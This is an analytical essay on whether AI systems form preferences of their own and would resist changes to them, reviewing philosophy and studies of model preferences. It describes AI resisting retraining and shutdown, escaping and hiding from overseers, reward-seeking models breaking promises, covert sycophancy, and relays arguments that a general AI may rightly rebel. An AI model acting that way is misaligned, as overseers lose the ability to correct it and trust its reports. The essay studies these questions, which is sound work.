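In a conversation hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker (*David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*), Deutsch pointed out that nobody in 1900 would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom would help to meet the demand for electricity in 2000, so a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted that a creative system must have no limits on its knowledge, but asked why it would need "no constraints on goals". Deutsch replied that the system would have to decide whether to pursue steam, electrochemistry or solar energy, and that without values it can change, it will eventually reach a dead end.

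This reply supports less than Deutsch needs. Steam and solar power are both ways to make electricity, and a machine could switch between them repeatedly without changing its goal of producing electricity. The example shows that a creative system must be free to revise its instrumental goals, but his conclusion also covers final goals. He gives a better example in the 2025 interview, where he says that a gardener has no fixed idea of the garden and works out what it should be while working on it. Here the aim itself develops during the work, as aims do in much human work, though gardeners rarely decide to make something other than a garden.

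Pinker also asked why a powerful computer would mind being a slave. Deutsch said he wouldn't call it general if it could happily serve us forever. That again makes his claim true by definition and leaves open whether a system that merely outperforms everyone would choose its own objectives.

The claim about proof in Deutsch's last step is also easy to overrate. You can't prove that your neighbour will never think of burning down your house, but this is no reason to expect him to do it. Controlling a system mostly means controlling what it does, and Deutsch's claim is about what it thinks.

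An AI could be entitled to rebel without wanting to. Human slaves rebelled because they hated being slaves, and it is an open question whether an artificial mind would hate it. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) builds on the comparison with child-raising to propose that people gradually reduce their control as an AI becomes a "subject", which can form its own norms and follow goals it has set itself. The paper warns that the AI may rebel if it grows weary of human control. But we know this weariness from people, and the paper doesn't show that a subject in its sense would have to feel it.

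Deutsch's remedy is to give such minds full rights and a place in an open society. He told Pinker that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. But children start with human brains and needs, which an artificial mind might lack.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) begins by noting that human minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, even when they seem as different as those of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. He then proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

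There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to represent a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire supports the thesis. Learning that skipped records contain costly errors gives the record-checking model a reason to read them only if it cares about errors, or about something that errors affect. New knowledge often changes its plans and instrumental goals, but does not by itself give it a new final goal.

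Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires.

This is a claim about which minds are possible. It counts against the view that a superintelligence *must* form new final goals because of its intelligence, and equally against the view that it must become kind. It leaves open which goals training will produce and whether a system will keep them. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply we could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal we like.

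Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would deliberately change its own final goal. For example, an agent that others do not trust might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let them verify this, so that they will deal with it. The agent would choose this new preference by its own standards, which would come from its earlier goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases that depend on the environment to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version says that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, while the weak version says only that each such pairing is possible in at least some environment. The paper's counterexamples refute only the strong version, so they do not refute Bostrom's basic claim that such pairings are possible.

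### Whether reason could change a system's ends

Some philosophers think that reason can discover objective moral truths. If they are right, a superintelligence might work out what is right and pursue it, whatever goal it had before. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this requires three assumptions: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them is compelled to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström calls the combination a tall order but accepts that it may be true. He also admits that part of his own defence of Bostrom is slightly circular, because it assumes that final goals can be stable.

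Bostrom answers that the thesis is about intelligence, not about being fully reasonable. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays, and so would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than feel slight pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man may still be excellent at planning. Similarly, an agent might be brilliant at finding means to its ends but lack whatever ability lets people grasp moral truths.

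This protects the thesis but makes it less informative about the systems people are building. Language models learn from huge amounts of moral argument, and we don't know whether they lack the ability to grasp moral truths, if such an ability exists. A system that discovered the moral truth might well depart from its developers' intentions, which would make the alignment half of the four-step argument correct, but it might also behave better than those developers do.

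Other critics think that Bostrom's definition of intelligence is too narrow. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that working out which goals are worth pursuing could also be a form of intelligence, and that an agent with this ability could question its assignments and decide whether to resist them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon use a similar distinction to criticise a common argument that AI poses an existential risk. One of them summarises the argument in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. Its first premise is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon object that the first premise relies on general intelligence, which could include the ability to reflect on goals, while the second relies only on skill at reaching a given goal.

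An AI system that can reflect on its goals could abandon them, but reflection might also lead it to keep them. People who think hard about whether to love their children generally go on loving them. An agent that never questions its goals could still be powerful enough to defeat the people overseeing it, so the argument that AI is dangerous does not obviously require a kind of intelligence that includes questioning one's goals.

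*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating knowledge from values. What an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence has values built into it. The paper concludes that scenarios in which a brilliant machine pursues a trivial goal are highly unrealistic. Language models did not evolve to survive, but training shapes their knowledge and their dispositions in the same weights. This may well make some combinations of intelligence and goal unlikely in practice, but it isn't evidence that they are impossible. A system whose knowledge and values developed together could still have values its makers did not want.

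### A system told to promote human welfare

It is hard to draw a sharp line between goals and beliefs, mainly because many goals are vague. Suppose developers tell a system to promote human welfare. It starts with the theory that people are better off the more of their wishes come true, so it writes their letters and does their children's homework. After years of research, it concludes that welfare depends mostly on doing difficult things for oneself. It then stops doing these tasks, which infuriates many of its users.

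One can argue that a system keeps its goal when it only changes how it pursues it. Doctors still wanted to make patients healthy when they gave up bleeding them, but had learned that bleeding was a bad way to do it. Bostrom allows for this by distinguishing a change in a goal from a change in our beliefs about it or our interpretation of it. His example of a real change is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake later, though they may not like children now. He also notes that an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to restate its original goal in new terms.

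But the doctors could count how many patients died, whereas two people could agree on every fact about how others live and feel and still disagree about whether a demanding life with fewer satisfied wishes is better than an easy one. The developers had left open what counts as welfare, so the system had to decide this to reach its new theory, and working out what such a goal means is partly working out what to pursue.

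Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* challenges the usual assumption that an AI has a fixed goal by which it judges everything it does. He uses "autonomy" in the philosopher's sense of deciding one's own goal. Dennis's 2020 commentary on that article explains that a system's ability to change its goals would rest on a nuanced understanding of them, and that its values would govern the changes. The welfare system fits this description well. It never found a reason to stop caring about welfare, but it came to understand welfare in a way that led it in a different direction.

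Whether it kept its goal depends on what the goal was:

- If it was to promote what the developers *meant* by welfare, their protests are evidence that it has made a mistake, and it should reconsider.
- If it was to promote welfare itself, whatever that turns out to be, the protests are just the opinions of people who may be wrong.
- If it was really to grant wishes, and "welfare" was only a label for that, the system has replaced its goal with a new one.

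We can't tell from the instruction to promote human welfare which of these goals training produced, and the system may have behaved identically under all three until it changed its theory. Even if the goal was welfare itself, I would say the system kept that goal only to the extent that new facts explain the change. Where the change required a value judgment nobody had made, the system formed part of the goal on its own. This supports a modest version of Deutsch's view. A system can rethink its objective deeply without becoming free to want just anything, because it still has to make sense of the objective it started with.

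For the developers, the practical result is the same under every description. Let *W*<sub>0</sub> and *W*<sub>1</sub> be the values that the old and new theories give to each outcome. Let *x* be an outcome where the system writes a letter for a user, and *y* one where she struggles through it herself. Then

*W*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) > *W*<sub>0</sub>(*y*), but *W*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) < *W*<sub>1</sub>(*y*).

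If the developers still prefer *x*, the system is no longer aligned with them over any set of choices that includes this pair, even if its view of welfare is correct.

### Which sense the argument needs

The claim that a capable system will form preferences its makers did not intend requires only that the system have a preference nobody planned. The shortcut habit would be enough, even if the model never reflected on it, and it would also rule out perfect alignment with the developers' intentions. Neither conclusion requires the kind of mind Deutsch describes, and both are compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

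A system can resist correction even when its developers intended the preference it is protecting. Suppose that in January the company deliberately trained its model to avoid tedious work, and in June, after a customer complains, it wants to train this out. The model still has the preference its developers intended in January, but they now want something different. If the model works against the retraining to protect that preference, it is resisting correction, because its preference differs from its overseers' and it is acting on that difference.

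A system could resist changes to a preference more strongly if it endorsed that preference. The willing addict would try to restore his craving if it faded, and a system that approved of a preference might similarly try to keep it, apart from anything it gained by acting on it. Choice matters more for Deutsch's moral claim, because it is much easier to see why a mind that sets its own ends could have a right to pursue them. Someone who is sure that machines can never choose freely may reject that claim, but this belief gives them no reason to expect that a machine will let people change its preferences.

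## Evidence on whether current models have preferences

The model that skipped customer records was a hypothetical example. Researchers usually test whether real language models have stable preferences by offering a model pairs of options, recording which it picks, and checking whether its choices are consistent with one another. The results are good evidence that models have some preferences, and that some of these were unplanned. The evidence is much more mixed on whether those preferences stay the same when the question changes.

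### How researchers measure a preference

In a forced choice, the model must pick option A or option B. A single answer is almost worthless as evidence of a preference, because many models lean towards the first option, or towards the second, regardless of content. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would favour the first of two equally attractive work tasks by odds of 257 to 1. Researchers therefore vary the order, ask many questions and count how often the model picks each option.

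They then look for a set of scores that would account for the counts. In the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like the rating system in chess, each option *i* has a score *β*<sub>i</sub>, and

*P*(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*β*<sub>i</sub> − *β*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. A computer adjusts the scores until the formula matches the observed choices as closely as possible. Wang and colleagues report scores in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, and one unit of *β* is about 174 Elo points. A 600-point gap is therefore 3.45 units of *β*, so the higher option should win with probability 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−3.45</sup>), or about 97%.

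Some patterns of choice can't be represented by scores. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A would need a higher score than itself. Someone with these preferences is easy to exploit. Holding B, they would pay a penny to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to get B back. Researchers count how many sets of three options produce such a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in about a quarter of the sets, so a much lower rate means the choices follow some kind of order.

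A model's choices can follow a consistent order without reflecting anything we would call values. A program that always picked the option earliest in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, in which it chose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Preferences over imagined outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known case that models have coherent values in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes (later studies that reuse the set count 510), such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving $5,000, or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, presenting each pair ten times in each order. They then fitted a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each outcome a spread as well as an average score, which allows preferences to be more consistent for some outcomes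 than for others.

The fitted scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly predicted 92.0% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three options contained a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The fit also tended to be better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation about 0.76). Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

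Some evidence suggests that the scores correspond to something inside the models. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, a simple statistical tool estimated the scores from the model's internal activity, and these estimates predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. In a model with a billion weights, the estimates did little better than chance. The scores were less closely linked to behaviour, which the researchers tested with open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Larger models more often named the option with their highest score, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only 36.6% of the time.

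The same team then tried to change that model's preferences. They used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with backgrounds drawn from US census data, and retrained Llama 3.1 8B on the assembly's preferences. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before retraining and 90.6% afterwards. So unplanned preferences can be changed, at least in a small model. But the retrained model still disagreed with the majority on almost one question in ten, and the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

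A more basic worry is that the choices were hypothetical, and nobody handed over $5,000 or a mug after the model answered. People often say they would choose one thing and then choose another when the choice is real, and models may do the same.

### Preferences over tasks the model has to do

Wang and colleagues required models to do the task they picked, so the choice had a consequence. They tested 20 models from ten companies.

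The test for tedium offered models two versions of the same job, one exactly twice as long as the other. The three dull jobs were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The three creative jobs included writing crossword clues and inventing silly expansions of real acronyms. A model that only preferred to write less would choose the short version equally often for both kinds. Most models chose it more often when the job was dull, even when both kinds of job needed the same amount of text.

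This gap was wider in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between the gap and a general capability score was 0.83. Among the nine that didn't reason, it was 0.58, which could be chance in so small a group.

For the "leisure" test, the researchers first let models write about any topic. The essays were very similar. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. The researchers then had a model infer 20 questions that might have prompted such essays, and mixed these with 180 questions from Quora. The leisure questions ranked first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests to explain a concept came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. A model's highest- and lowest-ranked categories were typically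 more than 600 points apart.

The "leisure" questions ask for the kind of text the model would have produced anyway, so it may choose them because they are the easiest to continue. The quality of the writing may also explain the choice, since a language model wrote all 20 of them, people wrote the other 180, and models in the same study favoured well-written questions. The choice counts as a preference in either case, but it may be a preference for a style of question rather than its subject.

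Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points compared with otherwise similar questions at the baseline rating. By the formula above, a model would choose the highly rated question over the baseline one only about 14% of the time. Only obscenity lowered scores more, by 463 points. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance covert sycophancy, in contrast to the open flattery of older models.

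The researchers argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. AI companies want to sell systems that do tedious work, and often reward models in training for doing it. A model trained heavily on programming might be expected to prefer fixing computer problems to musing about silence. In another experiment, using tasks from real occupations, models favoured scientific and technical work over real estate, and it is hard to think of anything in training that would teach them to dislike real estate.

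This argument relies on the lack of an obvious explanation, but less obvious ones exist. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people often complain about dull work. Wang and colleagues had no access to the base models, so they couldn't check whether the preferences were there before post-training. They suggest that sycophancy arises because human raters reward pleasing answers. Such a preference comes from the training scores, even though nobody wanted it. The case that developers didn't intend these preferences is therefore considerably stronger than the case that training doesn't explain them.

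### Preferences when the options change

If you prefer a holiday to a new bicycle, you should also prefer a slightly better holiday to that bicycle. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' choices are consistent in this way. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had a language model write seven versions of each, forming a ladder from worst (T1) to best (T7), with the original in the middle at T4. They kept 100 ladders after people and a second model checked them.

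They then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. For one ladder and one statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates. Here is one that passes their main test:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

The rate never falls as the outcome improves, so the curve is monotone. If the fifth number were 0.48, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the improved version slightly less often than the original. Each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the share that pass. For three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning before the answer, the scores were:

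| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved scores at every model size, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest one without it. But reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5, a model outside the GPT family, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Among the three sizes, the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns.

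When GPT-5.4 directly compared two steps of the same ladder without reasoning, it picked the better one 99.0% of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which step is better. They appeared when it compared those steps with something else. A model's choices form a cycle if it prefers T5 to T4, T4 to some statement B, and B to T5.

The pass mark is very strict about small dips, because one changed answer out of 20 moves a win rate by 0.05, which is enough to fail a curve that otherwise climbs steadily. Most curves did broadly rise, and the closest curve that never falls fitted the observed rates very well, with an average *R*² of 0.93. The test is also too easy on flat curves, which pass. A model that always answered "A" would produce a win rate of 0.5 at every step and score 100%. The top score, 80.1%, went to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning, whose average curve was notably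 flat. Only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend. These percentages are therefore good evidence that models' choices are often inconsistent, but they don't reliably rank models by coherence.

### The same question in a different setting

Models usually make choices about values while doing a task, and people rarely ask them outright to choose between, say, a mug and a cure for a disease. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 outcomes from the same set, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

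The broad order of outcomes changed little across the five contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts, where 1 means an identical order. Saving a life ranked above receiving money, which ranked above being in debt. However, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another was even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

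Some of the shifts involve the preferences that worry people most. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

The model's preferences may stay the same across contexts while it writes what it expects a pupil or a vlogger to write. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to distinguish this from a real change in preferences. The distinction matters because a preference for laziness that disappears when a role-play ends isn't the model's own. But asking the question without context doesn't reveal the "real" preference either. Models answered that version in a distinct, formal, essay-like style, and their rankings were often further than average from those in other settings.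 If a result about the value of a human life appears in only one setting, it is safest to treat it as a fact about the model in that setting.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji went with a tweet. They ran each query five times, with the models set to answer with little randomness, and more than half the queries got inconsistent answers. On mathematics, both models were highly consistent. The emoji result is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it looks, because guessing someone else's emoji isn't a choice between things the model might prefer. Even a real preference can show up as a tendency, as when someone who prefers tea orders it four times out of five.

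Zhang and colleagues found such tendencies when they looked at many answers together. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with a survey of about 95,000 people around the world. Individual answers varied, but each model's answers centred on much the same place, and most models fell outside the range of the national populations surveyed. The researchers attribute this to training that deliberately makes models steady and agreeable. If they are right, much of the stable core is roughly what developers intended.

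### Why the studies disagree about capability

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern, but the two teams were testing different things. A random set of three outcomes from the original list might contain a nuclear war, a coffee mug and $5,000, which even a model with only a rough ranking will order without a cycle. The ladders add outcomes that are close together in the ranking, which such a model can easily misorder. Bigger models could well be more consistent in ranking outcomes that are far apart without being any better at distinguishing close ones.

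The results also depend on which models are compared. Mazeika and colleagues compared models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights, and the smallest barely had a preference order. The clearest comparison in the ladder study covers only three models from one family. The smaller ones may have learned partly from the outputs of a larger one (distillation), so size may not be the only difference between them. The relationship between size and score is no clearer across families. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, scored 60.0% on the ladders, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

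Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models when the options were questions, with a correlation of −0.67. For work tasks, however, the link mostly disappeared once they left out models that strongly favoured the first or second position. Part of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from weaker models answering by position while stronger ones compare the options.

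Settling the question would require running both tests on one series of models that differ in size but share their training data, with no distillation. Researchers could fit scores to the original outcomes and use them to predict choices between new, slightly better or worse versions, excluding models that answer by position. If predictions for the new versions improved with capability about as fast as those for the originals, Mazeika and colleagues' claim would extend to preferences that generalise. If only predictions for the originals improved, more capable models would be more consistent about the original outcomes but little else. Ajayi and colleagues say that near-100% monotonicity and accurate predictions across all kinds of values would substantially strengthen the case for real coherence.

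### How training can create an aim nobody intended

Choice experiments can reveal a model's odd preference but not how it developed. To learn that, researchers compare versions of the model from different points in its training. Moving the coin was enough to expose what the coin-collecting agent had learned. A wrong goal is much harder to expose if a model learns to aim for high scores from the grader, the program that scores its outputs during reinforcement learning. Whenever the grader is right, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want.

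Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model is seeking reward. They took saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other's, graders reward honesty while the leadership values finishing the task. The researchers didn't put these claims in a prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

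Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that graders reward finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that graders reward honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it expected a grader to reward, and this dependence grew during training.

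To test whether the late version had just become better at absorbing documents, the team used harmless preferences about coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Over the training run, models sided increasingly with graders against users or developers. When the documents set two parties against each other with no grader involved, the documents' effect changed comparatively little, which suggests the shift was specific to graders. The result applies to unfinished versions without safety training, so it doesn't show how the public release of o3 would have behaved.

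Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for questions such as why training would push a model this way. It breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues suggest a more specific reason, that tracking the grader helps in many different environments.

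Suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that helps with only one kind is rewarded in about a thousandth of the training, while working out what the grader will reward can help in all of it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives much the same reason for thinking that training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere. *Physics of RL* also hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency in this model can be offset by multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor.

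But doing what developers intend also works everywhere, so variety alone gives no reason to expect a model to track the grader instead. Tracking the grader has an advantage when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that does so then scores higher than one that does the right thing. More accurate grading should shrink that advantage, although a perfect grader would also leave the two kinds of model indistinguishable in training. So varied training, the natural remedy for the coin problem, could make models more likely to track the grader wherever the grading is poor.

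It is also unclear whether a reward-seeking model would want a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish the two. Redwood Research suggests a reason to expect that the model would want the score for its own sake. Reasoning such as "please the grader now, for the sake of my hidden goal" includes an extra step that is never needed in training, and that step might disappear.

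### Which senses of "own" the evidence supports

Current models have preferences. The best evidence is that 20 models chose between tasks they then had to work on, with the options in random order, and largely agreed about which questions they would rather answer. Models' avoidance of obscene questions and their ranking of lives above money are stable enough to count as preferences, but a precise exchange rate between lives and dollars is not, since it can nearly double from one context to another.

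There is also good evidence that models have preferences nobody intended. Tedium aversion is probably one, but we have to infer what the companies wanted. The o3 result is stronger evidence of an unintended preference, because OpenAI researchers took part in the work and the paper calls the broken promises a clear alignment failure. This supports the claim that capable systems can form unintended preferences, but doesn't show that they must. The citizens' assembly experiment suggests that developers can remove at least some of these preferences.

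*Endorsement* is harder to test because the obvious method is to ask the model, and its answers about itself aren't very reliable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages that differed in four respects, such as safety and durability. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. When the models named the feature that had mattered most, it matched the one picked out by the formula only 61.0% of the time. Random guessing would match 25% of the time, so the reports carry some information. But if a model is often wrong about why it chose a drug, its statement that it approves of its preferences is weak evidence that it does.

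None of these studies was designed to test whether a model had *chosen* a preference by its own standards. The broken promises come closest. The two copies of the late model acted differently because they had different beliefs about what graders reward, much as the record-checking model would have read every record if the error figures had been different. In that limited sense, the late model had a reason for its choice. But the researchers supplied those beliefs, and the model had learned in training to care what a grader thinks. It worked out for itself only how to get a reward, which is an instrumental goal. To test whether a model can choose a preference by its own standards, an experiment would have to give it reasons against something it already values and see whether they lead to a new, lasting preference.

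## Whether a capable system would resist changes to its preferences

An unintended preference is a much smaller problem if developers can train it out, as one team largely did when it retrained a small model on the views of a simulated citizens' assembly. The four-step argument assumes that this would not work on a more capable system. Its third step is that such a system can defeat its overseers, but people lose control this way only if the system also tries. The usual reason for expecting it to try is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep that goal.

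### Judging a new goal by the old one

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) described tendencies he expected in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect their own goals. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who could give it the goal of burning them. The agent still loves books when it decides whether to allow the change, so it judges the change by what would happen to the books and finds it terrible.

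The same reasoning explains why Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. He might be content with that desire after taking the pill, but he doesn't have the desire when he decides, and he expects the pill to lead to more deaths.

Bostrom treats goal preservation as one case of *instrumental convergence*. Some things are useful for almost any final goal because having them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", so he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His other examples include survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He thinks that for software, keeping the goal is even more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little when someone deletes one copy, but by its own standards it loses a great deal if the goal changes in every copy.

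Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns because of what would happen if they didn't, and nobody would call that a drive. An AI system could likewise protect its goal without feeling anything about it.

An agent would not resist every change to its goals. It might delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter. If it wants to become compassionate, it might welcome a change that makes it compassionate. Omohundro adds that an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and let its enemies see it, to make its threats believable. In each case the agent still judges the change by its present goal, which happens to favour it.

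### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case

Yudkowsky's institute relies heavily on this reasoning. *The Problem* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that these goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. The institute expects that building one with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

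Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why wrong goals would be so dangerous. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, compares AI systems to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. We can't easily guess what a superintelligence would ultimately want, but we can guess some of what it would need. The article imagines a system with many strange goals, none of which is best served by people being alive, happy and free. The system doesn't hate anyone, but all its goals are at risk as long as people can rewrite it or shut it down. It therefore has an urgent reason to escape their control, and to hide what it is doing until they can't stop it. It also has reason to act quickly, because the same people might build a rival.

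Strange goals alone would not produce this behaviour, because a system whose goals all concerned the next ten minutes would gain nothing from a secure long-term position. The article assumes that at least some of the goals are open-ended, so that more time and resources always help. It also allows that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, but doesn't expect developers who are racing each other to build one.

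A companion article, *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, retells an old joke about someone who is glad not to like spinach, because if they liked it they would eat it, and they can't stand it. The joke works because their only reason not to eat spinach is that they dislike it, and that reason would disappear if they came to like it. Coming to enjoy murder is different, because the victims would still be dead.

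So the argument applies to preferences about what happens in the world, but not obviously to other preferences. Models' avoidance of tedious work could be either kind. If a model is simply disposed to pick other jobs, training it to pick dull ones takes away nothing else it values, but if it avoids dull jobs because it wants to spend the time on medical research, the training would take away some of that time.

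### When resistance pays

Having a reason to resist doesn't settle whether an agent will resist. Suppose an agent expects 100 units of what it values if it keeps its goal, and 5 if its developers change it. Resisting costs 20 units whether or not it works, and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the developers change the goal anyway. Resisting is the better choice when

100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) − 20 > 5,

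which simplifies to 95*p* > 20, so *p* has to exceed about 0.21. With a one in ten chance of success, the agent can expect −5.5 units from resisting, compared with 5 from giving in. With an even chance it can expect 32.5.

The agent has an incentive to resist at every value of *p*, because it would always rather have 100 units than 5. But it will resist only if its chance of success is high enough. A more capable system may be better at hiding things and persuading people, which raises *p*. It may also use fewer units in the attempt. If resisting took 5 units instead of 20, any chance better than 1 in 19 would be enough. A system that has always accepted retraining may therefore have done so because it never had a good opportunity to resist, so its past conduct is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

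More generally, if the agent expects *K* units from keeping its goal and *M* from the modified one, and resistance costs *c*, then resisting pays when

*p* > *c* / (*K* − *M*).

The size of the proposed change therefore matters as much as the agent's abilities. If the developers want only a small correction, after which the agent still expects 90 units, resisting gains it at most 10 units and uses up 20, so it does better to accept the correction even if resistance is certain to succeed. Punishing failed attempts also discourages resistance. If the developers respond to a failed attempt by deleting the agent, leaving it with nothing, the original threshold rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

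The downsides of resistance for a superintelligence depend on what it wants to avoid, as the philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*. The common assumption that they would be small is therefore an assumption about its desires. An agent that strongly objects to lying would see a serious downside to deceiving its developers, however good it was at deception.

### Whether almost any agent would want power

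An agent needs some power to keep a goal that people want to change. Much of the recent dispute is about whether agents would seek power regardless of their goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in various outcomes. At each point, the agent can bring about certain *lotteries*, which are sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Roughly, the more lotteries it can choose from, the more power it has. Tarsney assumes we know nothing about the agent's final goals except that it prefers some outcomes to others. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to take the first branch than the second. If the first branch widens the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to take it.

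That much of the thesis is true, but most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose a restaurant will serve you one of four dishes at random, and you can have one of two vouchers. The veto voucher lets you rule out one dish, leaving the other three equally likely. The favourite voucher lets you name one dish, which then has a one in two chance of being served, while each of the others has a one in six chance.

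Someone who likes everything except oysters should take the veto voucher, which guarantees her a good meal, but someone who likes only oysters should take the favourite voucher, which gives him a one in two chance of getting them instead of one in three. Neither voucher simply gives more power than the other. Tarsney uses a choice with this structure to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict which situation an agent with unknown goals will prefer.

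He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. The thesis is therefore most useful for predictions about the institute's scenario, where a superintelligence could realistically take over, and much less useful in a world where many powerful parties keep each other in check. Even an agent that could gain near-absolute power might not try if it expected to do well without it, or if trying meant sacrificing a lot.

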